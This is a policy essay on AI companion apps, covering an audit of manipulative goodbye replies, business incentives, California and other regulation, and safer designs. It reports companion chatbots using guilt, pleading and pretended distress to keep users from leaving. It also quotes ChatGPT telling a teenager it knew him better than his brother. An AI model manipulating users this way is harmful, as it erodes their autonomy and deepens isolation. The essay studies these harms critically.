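An AI companion has no lethal dose, so restricting adults' access as tightly as methadone would be hard to justify. If companions were available only on prescription, a housebound woman who struggles to get an appointment might go without. Doctors would also choose patients badly, because loneliness is a poor guide to who becomes dependent. Other support could matter more than it does with methadone, because methadone relieves withdrawal but a chatbot can't supply the friends an isolated person lacks.

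Companies hold every conversation, so they could monitor users more closely than any clinic. But a doctor has a duty of confidentiality. In the Brookings webinar *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the policy researcher Darrell West pointed out that US health privacy law protects what a young person tells a therapist but not what they tell an AI companion. Close monitoring by a company that sells personal data could itself be harmful.

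### What happens when a user says goodbye

The best evidence on how companion apps treat users who want to stop comes from an audit of six popular apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used GPT-4o to play a human user in 200 conversations on each app. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

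Five of the six apps gave manipulative replies, on average 37.4% of the time. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, gave none. It focuses on well-being, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the user feel guilty, demanded an answer, or described the character physically holding the user back.

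The audit does not show that the companies wrote or intended these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked from popular characters, many of which users had created. A character written as a possessive boyfriend will object when someone leaves. But the companies choose which characters to display, and they could instruct all of them to accept a goodbye.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers built their own chatbot and paid 1,161 American adults to talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The table gives the averages.

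| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

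Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. People who stayed did not report expecting to enjoy the conversation more. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely.

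The hint was the most effective tactic, and people did not hold it against the app. Customers are therefore unlikely to make companies drop it, though they may make them drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing.

The extra time is small. Suppose someone has five chats a day and says goodbye in a quarter of them, slightly above the highest rate in the three sets of chatbot logs that De Freitas and colleagues examined and about double the rate in the other two. If 37% of those goodbyes led to a hint that kept the person for an extra 82 seconds, the total would be about 38 seconds a day, too little to crowd out friends. The effect could be larger for people who are attached to their companion, as De Freitas predicts, but nobody has tested this. The participants had only just met the chatbot, and talking to it for 15 minutes rather than five made no difference.

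The stronger objection to these messages is that they interfere with the user's decision to stop. A lonely man who decides to go to bed but stays up to comfort a character that claims to need him has a little less control over his evening.

Replika told Wired in 2025 that its companion makes it easy to log off and encourages breaks. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study.

### What companion companies earn money from

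Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that the problem extends beyond a few bad messages to how companies make money. They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which people use companion apps to feel less lonely, but the company profits if they stay lonely and keep using the product. They accept that a company must also offer something users value, but say its interests conflict with the user's when deeper attachment brings in revenue and makes the user worse off.

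Most companion apps are free to try and charge for a subscription or extras, such as romantic content. Muldoon and Parke describe a companion that sent a voice message the user had to pay to hear, with the text, "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time." They also cite a study of Replika's app store reviews that found about 800 complaints of unwanted sexual content, some from users who had asked the chatbot to stop.

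These incentives differ from a tobacco company's in one respect. A tobacco company earns more when its customers smoke more, but a companion company that charges a flat subscription earns no more when a subscriber chats longer, and it spends more on computing. The subscription therefore rewards the company for keeping customers from month to month, not for lengthening their chats. It still needs them to use the app, because people probably cancel a companion they have stopped talking to.

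If companion apps carried advertising, they would earn more the longer people used them. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that the apps earn about three cents per hour of use, and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. Annual revenue from someone who chats for two hours a day would then rise from about $22 to about $110.

Muldoon and Parke's argument is theoretical, and the audit only partly supports it. In the argument's favour, the only app without paid extras was also the only one that gave no manipulative replies. But among the other five, Chai had the lowest rate of such replies even though it carried advertising, and the rate for Replika, which had no advertising, was more than twice as high. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from other differences between them. Muldoon and Parke also leave out general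 assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use for company and whose makers have other sources of income.

### What the current rules change

The table sorts the main laws and proposals by whether they act on the number of users, the amount each person uses, or the harm per use.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Harm per use, and use by minors |
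| California, SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Use by minors, and harm per use |
| Chinese rules on companions | In force since July 2026 | Use and harm per use |
| Washington state law | Passed in March 2026 | Use |
| GUARD Act (US federal bill) | Proposed; before Congress in May 2026 | Number of users under 18 |
| Bernstein's framework | Proposed | All three |

Under California's SB 243, companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 1119*, 2026). TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots* adds that people harmed by a breach can sue and that the reminders must come every three hours.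 A teenager who chats for two hours every evening might therefore never see one.

The state's second law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it goes further than the first law. It limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires safety plans, and obliges companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable. Californian laws normally take effect the following January, so companies probably don't have to comply yet. OpenAI supported the law, saying it combines strong protections with continued access to useful tools.

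Neither Californian law does much to limit use by adults. The Chinese ban on inducing emotional dependence is broader, but it is hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure dependence. Washington's law prohibits manipulative engagement features, which a regulator can check more easily. For example, an inspector could repeat the goodbye audit in a few days.

Many lawmakers favour reminders that a chatbot is not human, but little evidence supports them. The researchers Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius have cautioned against continuous reminders (The State News, 2026). Many attached users already know that their companion is artificial and grieve for it anyway, so they would learn nothing from a reminder. Reminders might also hurt people who talk to a chatbot because they have nobody else.

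### Treating companions like medicines

In the most ambitious proposal, *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), Seton Hall University law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that American regulators should treat companions somewhat like medicines. Before launching one, a company would have to show that the product has safeguards against serious harm and does not encourage excessive use or displace human relationships. After launch, the company would report problems and changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with the chatbot. A regulator could recall an unsafe product until the company had fixed it.

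Bernstein argues that bills described as bans on companions for minors are really recalls, because a company could bring back a redesigned product. She expects the power to force a recall to matter more than how often regulators use it, since carmakers and drug companies usually recall products voluntarily once a regulator can force them to.

This is the only proposal here that would make companies show that their apps are less harmful than the alternative, which is the first condition for a good substitute. But a trial would need about 1,800 people and at least a year to detect a modest fall in recovery from isolation, and a company might replace the underlying model before the trial ended. A regulator could approve a design instead of each version, and rely on reports from companies to detect problems later. That would provide weaker evidence than is required for a medicine, but much better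 evidence than there is now.

Recalls could also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Bernstein notes that software is easy to recall because a company can disable a harmful feature remotely. For an attached user, this could feel like Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play. A company may have to remove a dangerous feature at once, but other recalls should include notice and support. Bernstein accepts that changes distress users and sees this as a reason to act before more people become attached.

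ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes the opposing case in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), arguing that bans would cut young people off from support that well-designed companions can provide at any hour. Critics make the same objection to strict methadone rules, but it is weaker here because trials have shown that methadone treatment works, while no comparable trial shows that companions help teenagers.

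### What a lower-risk companion might look like

A company or charity that wanted to offer a companion on harm-reduction terms would have some evidence to go on, but not much.

| Feature | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking manner | Yes, for four weeks |
| Neutral reply to a goodbye | Yes, but only for its effect over the next few minutes |
| Prompts to contact other people | Only as part of a larger app |
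| Time limits chosen by the user | Not in companions |
| Notice before a change or closure | No |

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a cooler manner produced less attachment without measurable harm to health. De Freitas, who thinks attachment to a companion can be good for people, would keep more of the warmth. He recommends keeping the companion's constant availability, validation and empathy while removing guilt appeals, pretended distress and abrupt updates. He argues that a companion that seems to suffer makes users feel responsible for it, so leaving means abandoning someone in need as well as losing a source of comfort. He suggests that older people who have lost a spouse or a pet may be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to care for.

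Both approaches would remove pretended distress, which seems the easiest place to start because users would lose only the pressure to stay. Reducing warmth is a harder choice because warmth is part of what people come for, and no trial has shown whether an isolated person is better off with a warm companion or a cool one.

A companion could also encourage users to contact other people. When a woman describes a bad day, it might ask whether she has told her sister. Flourish gives prompts like this, but its trial did not test them separately from the rest of the app. For someone with no one to contact, the prompt would have to suggest an actual person or group, such as a volunteer to phone or a local lunch club. At worst, chatbots have done the opposite. In the Brookings webinar, Bernstein quoted a message in which ChatGPT told Adam Raine that his brother had met only the version of Adam that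 Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend.

Letting users set their own limits would preserve their autonomy better than having the company set them. A man who knows he stays up too late could tell the app at noon to close at midnight. The limit would need to be hard to undo just before midnight. British gambling sites deal with a similar problem by making customers wait at least 24 hours before they can raise a deposit limit. But the people who most need a limit may not set one. An app that closes at midnight would still need to direct anyone in crisis to human help.

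Companies could make the supply more secure by promising three months' warning before they close an app or make a major change to a companion's personality. A company about to go bankrupt could not be relied on to honour this promise unless it had set money aside to keep the service running. Researchers have also proposed ending the service gradually, but nobody has yet tested this.

### Would users leave for a riskier companion?

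Bernstein argues that a company that makes its companion safer will lose users to competitors that don't. In the webinar, she added that users who meet safeguards on one platform move to another. She gives no figures for either claim. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues offer some indirect support, since people found a warm AI more engaging than a cold one and mostly preferred a flattering one.

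Removing needy or coercive replies is a safety measure that might help a company keep more customers, since these replies made people more inclined to quit the app in the experiments on goodbyes. The company would lose engagement mainly by giving up hints and flattery, which people tend to like or not notice.

Making a companion app safer can reduce total harm even if some users leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app causes 8 units of harm per user a year, a safer version would cause 6, and a riskier rival causes 11. If everyone who leaves goes to the rival, the safer version still reduces total harm as long as fewer than 40% of users leave, because (8 − 6)/(11 − 6) = 0.4. If some of them spend the time with friends instead, the company could lose even more users and still reduce total harm. But shareholders might not accept losing a third of the customers, even for that result.

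Bernstein proposes holding every company to the same minimum standard. To reach companies based abroad, she would require Apple and Google to remove non-compliant apps from their American stores. This would stop most casual users from switching to a riskier app, but some of the most attached users would probably find a way around it, such as by running a freely available model on their own computer.

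Researchers could use California's new time limits to measure switching. Before the limits take effect, they could recruit teenagers from California and from a state without limits who use AI companions heavily, then record which chatbots they use and how much time they spend with friends over the following year. If the Californians mostly moved to apps that ignore the law, their total hours with chatbots would hardly change.
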